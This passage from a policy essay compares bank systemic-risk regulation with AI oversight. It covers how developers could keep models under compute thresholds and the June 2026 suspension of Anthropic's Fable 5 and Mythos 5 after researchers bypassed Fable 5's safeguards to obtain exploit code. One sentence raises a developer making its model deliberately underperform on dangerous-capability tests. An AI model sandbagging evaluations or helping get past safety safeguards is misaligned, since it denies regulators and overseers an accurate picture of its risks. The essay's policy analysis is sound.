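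| Average of every day | 0.3 | 236 |

With quarter-end averages, the bank could still get the full benefit by briefly cutting this lending at the end of each quarter. Daily averages would require it to cut about €40 billion of this lending for the whole year, which would actually make it a smaller part of the system.

Some evidence suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of the leverage ratio, a simple limit on borrowing. EU banks could calculate the ratio from quarter-end figures, while banks in some other places had to use daily averages. The EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others. Garcia and colleagues cite an older study of American banks, in which much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared once regulators relied more on quarterly averages.

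In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages, preferably of daily figures, for the ten indicators that are now measured on a single day. Banks would calculate the averages themselves and still report once a year. The Committee would accept less frequent figures for items that are hard to value daily, such as level 3 assets, but warned that banks might then move their window dressing to those items. The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed both daily and monthly averaging because of the cost.

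The proposal would have first applied to the figures for the end of 2026, after a trial year. The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) still called for year-end data. On 16 October 2026 the Committee published its final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method, according to BIS's *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

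American regulators have moved more slowly. The US rules already use a daily average for one indicator, a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging most of the others too, but it never adopted the plan. It issued a new surcharge proposal on 19 March 2026. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue on behalf of the largest banks that it doesn't lower surcharges enough. At the start of December, EconoTimes reported that the Fed was preparing to finalise its rule. A day later, Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, still described the reforms as a future change.

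### Ways to stay below an AI threshold

Averaging would not help with training compute, which has no year-end dip. Revenue is a little more like a bank's indicators. A company expecting $510 million in sales could stay under the $500 million threshold in California and New York by starting a large contract in January instead of December, but it would have to postpone even more sales to stay under it the next year. The three-year spending total in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would be harder to shift.

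To stay under a compute threshold, a company has to act earlier, and its simplest option is to train with less compute. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 9 × 10^24 and lose very little capability, because a clear improvement usually takes several times as much compute.

A developer could also move compute to stages that the regulator doesn't count. The EU's rules count reinforcement learning but not, for example, the training of auxiliary models that score a model's answers. They also exclude the compute that customers use when they run the model, so a company could train a model less and let it work longer on each problem.

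Distillation, or learning from another model's outputs, is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains on 100 billion tokens of answers from a rival's model, which has 37 billion active parameters. Generating them takes:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The EU's rules count this compute if the answers are not public, but it is less than a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold. A company could do the same with its own large model, keeping that model for internal use and selling only a small model trained on its answers. The small model would be below the threshold, and the large one might be outside the AI Act because the company never put it on the market.

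Companies could also avoid the EU threshold by splitting the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2.7 × 10^24. The total, 1.17 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below it. The second used less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's indicator it does not become the provider of a modified model. Two companies could reach only about 1.33 × 10^25 this way, a third above the threshold, and the Commission could depart from its indicator in an obvious case.

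### Avoidance and efficiency can look the same

Two developers could each release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, one because better data made a longer run unnecessary and the other because it stopped early to avoid the four extra duties. The regulator's records would look the same for both, and the models would be equally dangerous if they were equally capable.

Banks' year-end window dressing was detectable because their balance sheets grew again in January. Training compute has no such rebound, and developers have a strong reason to use less of it regardless of the law, because it is expensive. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, but this isn't evidence of avoidance, because DeepSeek released it about seven months before the duties for systemic-risk models began to apply. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's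 law, but this isn't evidence of avoidance either, because halving a training run of that size also saves a lot of money.

Banking has a similar ambiguity. A bank that compresses its derivatives in December removes contracts that nobody needed. If it does not replace them in January, the financial system is simpler, as the regulator intended.

No direct public evidence shows that a company has held a model below a compute threshold, or reorganised its work, to escape designation. This is only weak reassurance, because the duties are new and companies rarely publish their compute. A regulator could look for bunching, an unusual number of models just below the threshold and few just above it, but public estimates are too rough for this. For example, Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores could easily put a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the wrong side of the threshold.

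The closest documented case concerns AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. A year later the government dropped the data-rate limit and restricted the A800 too. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had adapted in the same way. The episode shows that companies in this industry will design a product to stay within a regulatory threshold when enough money depends on it.

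In the bank studies, the banks that responded most were close to a boundary and short of capital. The nearest equivalent in AI, and so the first place to look for avoidance, is probably a small developer about to train its first model near 10^25 FLOP. Testing and security would be a large new expense for that developer. A company that already has several systemic-risk models has paid for much of this, so it gains less by keeping one more model below the threshold.

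### Remedies for each kind of avoidance

Each kind of avoidance needs a different remedy, and none of the remedies is free.

| What the company does | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stops just short of the line | Notification and basic tests in a band below it | More models for the regulator to look at |
| Moves effort to uncounted stages | Count more stages, and add a trigger based on capability | Longer rules and more disputes |
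| Learns from a larger model | Compare the new model's abilities with the larger one's | The larger model may belong to a rival |
| Divides work between companies | Add up the compute of every company involved | One company may not know what another used |
| Misreports its compute | Records that an independent auditor has checked | Records may not show what a computation was for |

Cumulative counting is the counterpart of averaging, and the EU and the two states already use it for training after a model's release. The EU could extend it to distillation by counting all of the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. Nobody could then escape the threshold by selling a small copy, but a tiny phone model that had learned from a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model would count as one itself, even if its abilities were very limited. It would be fairer to compare the two models' abilities and give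 the small model the same duties if it does nearly as well as the large one on dangerous tasks.

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator disregard an arrangement that exists only to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act has one, which forbids a company to split up its services to get around the gatekeeper thresholds. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act have nothing similar. To use such a clause, the regulator has to prove why the company did something, and an engineer can nearly always supply a technical reason. When training is divided among companies, it would be simpler to add up the compute of all those under common control, whatever their motives, much as the Basel Committee scores a banking group as a whole.

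Lying about the amount of compute should be fairly easy to catch if the regulator asks for records. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second that runs at 40% of it:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, about 7 million chip-hours would cost $14 million, so if a developer rents its chips, its cloud provider will also have a record of the computing. It is harder to prove what the chips were used for. A developer could label part of a training run as an experiment, and the invoice would look the same. Regulators could ask companies to log the purpose of each large job when it starts, before anyone knows whether the total will be close to the threshold.

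Using several indicators helps only if the regulator combines them well. Derivatives make up only 6.67% of the Basel score, but US banks concentrated on cutting them because doing so cost little. A company can lower an averaged score by reducing whichever indicator is easiest, but if any single indicator can trigger designation, it has to stay below the threshold on all of them. Pre-training loss would be a poor trigger because a developer can easily make it look worse. Tests of dangerous abilities would be better, though a developer might try to make its model do badly on those too, so the regulator would need to run some of them itself.

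If Naylor and colleagues are right about why banks just above a boundary do less window dressing, discretion near the line may prevent avoidance even when officials rarely use it. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it first has to learn that the model exists. The EU could require providers to notify the Commission of any model above 5 × 10^24 FLOP and submit a few test results, with no other duties unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission would then learn of a model even if its developer stopped at 9 × 10^24. Some developers might stop at 4.9 × 10^24 instead, but they would be giving up about half of their compute to avoid submitting a notification and a few test results.

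## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models: interconnectedness and substitutability in AI

Even a compute threshold that no one could get around would not show a regulator who would suffer if a model suddenly stopped working. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models after an order from the US government. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the episode to the links between banks in 2008. The most important of those links has no counterpart in AI, though some of the others do.

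### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

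Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Customers using the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

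| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government issues its order, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, with cloud customers to follow |

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This was worrying because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a good enough bypass could give the general public Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

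Anthropic denied that the bypass had done this. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government's letter did not explain its concern. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review.

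Anthropic left its other models running, so the easiest replacement for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8. There seems to be no public count of how many customers switched to it, went to a competitor or waited, and no public estimate of what the interruption cost. The cost was probably modest for most customers, because they had had access to Fable 5 for only three days and few are likely to have built anything that would not run on their previous model.

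The Glasswing partners probably lost more. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders had to work without it for at least two weeks.

Fable 5 also came back slightly different. A new filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance.

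### Carney's comparison and the Technology Stability Board

Carney led Canada's central bank during the 2008 crisis and later the Bank of England. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* quotes him as saying, two days after the shutdown, that "we have similar things in terms of model risk". He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards. Ten days earlier, when he presented Canada's AI strategy, he had warned that the country was too dependent on foreign suppliers, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

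Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board would apply the Financial Stability Board's model to AI, though its powers are less clear than its purpose. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Hemmadi (2026) that at the G7 summit in June, the company's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set common AI standards, and that Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. The political risk consultancy Eurasia Group had earlier proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on the same model.

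In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a new safety organisation with his foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In November, Carney called for ways to monitor AI and for countries to share lessons from incidents, which suggests what the organisation might do. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of his meeting with China's president that week named no mechanism or timetable.

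The Financial Stability Board relies on national authorities to apply its recommendations, so a similar board for AI could not have overruled the US government in June. But it might have got governments to agree beforehand on how much notice to give each other, and what evidence to share, before cutting off a model that their allies use.

### Does one AI failure cause another?

Banks can cause each other to fail through their claims on one another, such as loans, or through something they share, such as an asset they all own.

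In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine, Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano list interconnectedness and common exposures as separate sources of systemic risk. They also list lack of substitutability, borrowing, and funding that investors can withdraw faster than a firm can sell its assets. They argue that AI can make all five worse, for example because a few companies supply the models and the models resemble one another.

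No other AI company failed in June 2026 because Anthropic's models were unavailable, and competitors may even have gained customers. The evidence for interconnectedness in AI is much stronger for things that companies share.

AI companies are most clearly connected through the suppliers they share. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file caused an outage at Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites and blocks attacks. For about three hours, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models, but someone who paid for both as a precaution could still have lost both. A month earlier, a fault at Amazon's cloud business had disrupted Perplexity, an AI search company, and Lloyds, a British bank, on the same day.

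Products built on one model also create interconnectedness. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of several Claude models to Windsurf, a maker of coding software that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It stayed in business by getting some capacity from other companies that host Claude and by offering its customers Google's Gemini at a discount, but its users had trouble reaching Claude in the meantime. In this case the disruption did pass down the value chain, from the model's provider to a product and then to the programmers using it.

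Models can also make the same mistakes at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

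A company that asks a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it might expect. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 1%, and a third of those, or about 0.33%, would be the same wrong answer, which the check would miss. Now suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, and that they then agree 60% of the time:

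10% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%

The check misses about nine times as many errors. The one-half figure is invented, and some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found probably comes from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which might fool a person too. Still, buying from two companies protects better against an outage than against a mistake.

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr sees the same problem in financial markets. In a speech on 16 November 2026, he warned that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might all react to news in the same way, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. A flaw in those models could disrupt a whole market. Barr added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. He also worried about AI agents that move customers' deposits at the first sign of trouble. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr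 warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him on the danger of "significant market volatility or even systemic risk".

That second danger can arise even when every agent works exactly as its owner wants. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. If thousands of agents compared banks every minute, they might withdraw as much in an hour.

### How easily can users switch?

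Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply users can replace a service that stops. For a single user, the cost of an outage has three parts:

cost = (days with no replacement × daily value of the service) + (remaining days × daily value lost by using the second-best) + cost of switching

Suppose an insurer gains $100,000 a day by using a model to process claims, and $90,000 a day with the next best model. It needs three days and $50,000 of testing to switch. If its usual model is unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, the cost is:

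(3 × $100,000) + (16 × $10,000) + $50,000 = $510,000

If the insurer had tested the second model beforehand and could switch at once, it would lose 19 × $10,000 and pay the same $50,000 for testing, or $240,000 in all. Preparation more than halves the cost. Almost all of the cost comes from having no replacement ready if the outage lasts a day, and from the difference in quality between the models if it lasts a year.

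The same interruption can be trivial for one user and disastrous for another. British financial regulators already ask firms to set an "impact tolerance", the longest interruption to an important service that they could allow. A law office might manage for a month without its usual model. A hospital that uses a model to decide which emergency patients to see first might cope for only four hours without it but need two weeks to check that another model is safe. Dependence on a model is a serious problem when switching takes longer than the user can wait.

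Companies rarely switch AI suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. They may have found switching hard, or they may have been happy with their supplier. Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, found that year that 37% of the large companies it surveyed used five or more models, which suggests that switching is easier. But it also reported that switching was getting harder as companies built agents, because the instructions and checks for a long series of steps have to suit a particular model. Neither firm asked what would happen if a model suddenly became unavailable.

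Surveys of individual companies also miss a problem that appears only when everyone moves together. Imagine that provider A handles 40% of all requests, B and C handle 30% each, and B and C can each increase their output by a tenth. Any one of A's customers could switch in minutes. If A fails, though, B and C have room for only another 6% of all requests:

6 ÷ 40 = 15%

The other 85% of A's requests cannot be served until someone adds more chips. This rush would overload the companies that customers turn to, whereas a bank run drains the bank they leave.

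Substitutes can also become unavailable for the same reason as the original. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A foreign company that planned to use the newest models from two American suppliers could have found both restricted, so the right backup depends on the cause of the disruption.

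| Cause of the outage | Same model on another cloud | Rival American model | Downloaded model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud platform fails | Helps | Helps if hosted elsewhere | Helps |
| The developer goes bankrupt | May help for a while | Helps | Helps |
| Washington restricts one company's model | No help | Helps | Helps if it is another company's |
| Washington restricts several companies' best models | No help | May not help | Helps |
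| Many models share a flaw | No help | May not help | May not help |

Downloaded models do well in the table because nobody can switch them off remotely. But the user needs suitable chips and staff, has to install any safety updates, and may have to accept a weaker model. The model's origin also matters to a government worried about foreign control. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, but a Canadian ministry might not want to run a Chinese model on its network.

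There are few tasks that only one model can do, and those tasks can be dangerous. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, defenders had no equal substitute for it, and an attacker who stole it would have none either. Fable 5 had far more users and much closer substitutes. Anthropic argued in its own defence that suspending Fable 5 removed no danger, because other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made it do. Its proposed method for grading future bypasses of safeguards starts with how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.

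### Where the bank analogy breaks down

AI models have no financial claims on one another, so they have no direct equivalent of the chain of losses that Carney faced in 2008.

The companies that make AI models may be financially interconnected. Barr said that AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets now exceed $3 trillion and have grown faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The arrangements are so complicated that investors may struggle to tell who would bear the losses. If one large AI company could not pay for the data centres it had promised to rent, the builders and their lenders would suffer, just as they would if the tenant were an airline. This is a serious but ordinary financial risk, and it is hard to assess from a model's abilities. Bank supervisors and the FSOC are better placed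 to deal with it than the AI Office.

Recovery also differs between AI models and banks. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on because the model was undamaged. A bank that closes for 19 days usually can't resume normal business, since its depositors will want their money and its best borrowers will have gone elsewhere.

A model can also outlast the company that made it. When a bank fails, someone has to take over its deposits and loans. If a developer of downloadable models fails, existing copies keep working, though nobody may be left to fix their faults. Closed models don't have this protection, so regulators could ask their developers to arrange for another company to run them after a bankruptcy, roughly as banks plan for their own orderly failure. Such an arrangement would not have helped in June, because the order covered the models themselves, regardless of whose computers they ran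 on.

Carney's comparison is therefore better as advice than as an explanation. Redundancy and diversity are good remedies for dependence on a few suppliers, but they help less with shared errors and do nothing about the danger that led the US government to act.

### How existing law measures dependence

Financial regulators already designate technology companies on which banks depend. In the EU they do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses, and it lists four things that supervisors must consider about a supplier:

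- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of its customers
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far they rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace, because there are few real alternatives or because moving data and software would be slow, costly or risky

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors. For each supplier that supports a critical function, the firm must state whether replacing the supplier would be easy, moderately complex, highly complex or impossible, and whether the firm has an exit plan. Collecting this information from customers avoids the problem that a model's provider often cannot see who depends on it. A bank would have to report the fraud-detection software it buys and,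 ideally, the model inside it. But banks make these assessments themselves, and a bank that has never tried to switch suppliers may be too optimistic.

The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities used the registers to choose the first 19 critical suppliers. A company they intended to designate had six weeks to respond. The authorities published the list on 18 November 2025. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and companies such as Bloomberg, IBM and SAP, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Cloudflare, whose outage was the same day, is not on it either.

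Supervising cloud platforms covers part of the risk from AI, because many banks use models through them. It would not have covered the June suspension, when Fable 5 was unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms even though the companies' computers were working normally.

Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how many firms use the supplier and how essential its services are. When regulators recommend a supplier, they also look at how easily firms could replace it. Designated companies must report incidents and test their plans for dealing with them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to start with the major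 AI and cloud companies.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, made the same connection in an August 2026 letter. He warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyberattacks and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because the system relies on highly concentrated suppliers (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He asked firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems from scratch after an attack. Bailey also said that many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models, according to Seers, writing for Reuters.

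Bailey's warning combines the two dangers. A very capable model makes an attack on a shared supplier more likely to succeed, and concentration makes the result worse. This could happen even if few people use the model and the supplier has nothing to do with AI.

The European Commission used a much simpler measure, the number of users, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act in August 2026. The threshold is 45 million users, the same as for platforms. OpenAI had reported about 41 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million for the following six. The count was therefore far above the threshold around ten months before the Commission acted.

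User numbers measure reach, which is only loosely related to dependence. Most people who lose ChatGPT for an afternoon can ask Gemini or look something up themselves. The figure also leaves out companies that have built OpenAI's models into their own products, where an outage could do more harm. Measuring reach makes sense for a law about illegal content and effects on public debate, since those grow with the size of the audience. The extra duties under that law include independent audits but not a backup for users who cannot do without the service. The threshold of 10,000 business users in the AI Act's Annex XIII also measures reach.

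### One list or two?

There is a reasonable case for putting dangerous models and indispensable models on one list. The AI Office is small, the same few companies would account for most entries, and a provider would prefer to deal with one set of officials. A decision about a model's danger can also cut off people who depend on it, as happened in June 2026, so someone has to weigh both the danger and the disruption.

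Two lists would still work better, because averaging capability and use can hide a dangerous model, as the invented scorecard for Basalt and Reed showed. The events of June also showed that the two lists would often have to name different things. The list for danger would name particular models, since Mythos 5 can do things that Haiku 4.5 cannot, while the list for dependence would usually name services or suppliers. A company that has used Claude for two years may not care which version it gets, as long as one of them works.

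| | List for dangerous capability | List for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | A model | A service or supplier |
| Main evidence | Tests of what the model can do, with and without safeguards | Customers' registers, exit plans and experience of outages |
| Main duties | Evaluation, safeguards, protection against theft | Backups, notice before withdrawal, help with switching |
| Best reason for removal | The model adds little to what attackers can already do | Critical users can switch before they suffer serious harm |
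| Likely entry | Mythos 5 | A cloud platform, or a model service used by many hospitals |

Fable 5 would have been a borderline case. After three days on the market it had hundreds of millions of potential users, but probably no hospital depended on it to function, so it would not have belonged on the dependence list. Whether it belonged on the other list would depend on how well its safeguards separated it from Mythos 5, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. A downloadable model could be on that other list for years and never reach the dependence list, because its users already have their own copies.

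The dependence list could reasonably start with sectors where an interruption is most dangerous, such as finance, health care and electricity. DORA already provides the forms for finance. Extending them to every business that uses AI would create a lot of paperwork about products that could be unavailable for a week with little effect.

However, a dependence list could create something like the implied promise of rescue that comes with designating a bank. A listed provider could argue that its model was too important to restrict, however dangerous it was, and might try to make customers more dependent to strengthen that argument. The duty to help customers switch is therefore the most important of the provider's duties. If hospitals have tested a second model, a regulator can suspend the first without putting patients at risk.

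Regulators would also need a rule for models and services that appear on both lists. Unless the danger is immediate, as when criminals are already using a model to attack a power grid, the authority that wants to restrict a model could first check who depends on it, then stop new sign-ups, give critical users a few days to switch, and cut off the rest. The US government did none of this on 12 June. A few days' delay would have been easier to accept in that case because, if Anthropic's tests are right, people could have got the same results from a much weaker model without a bypass. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.
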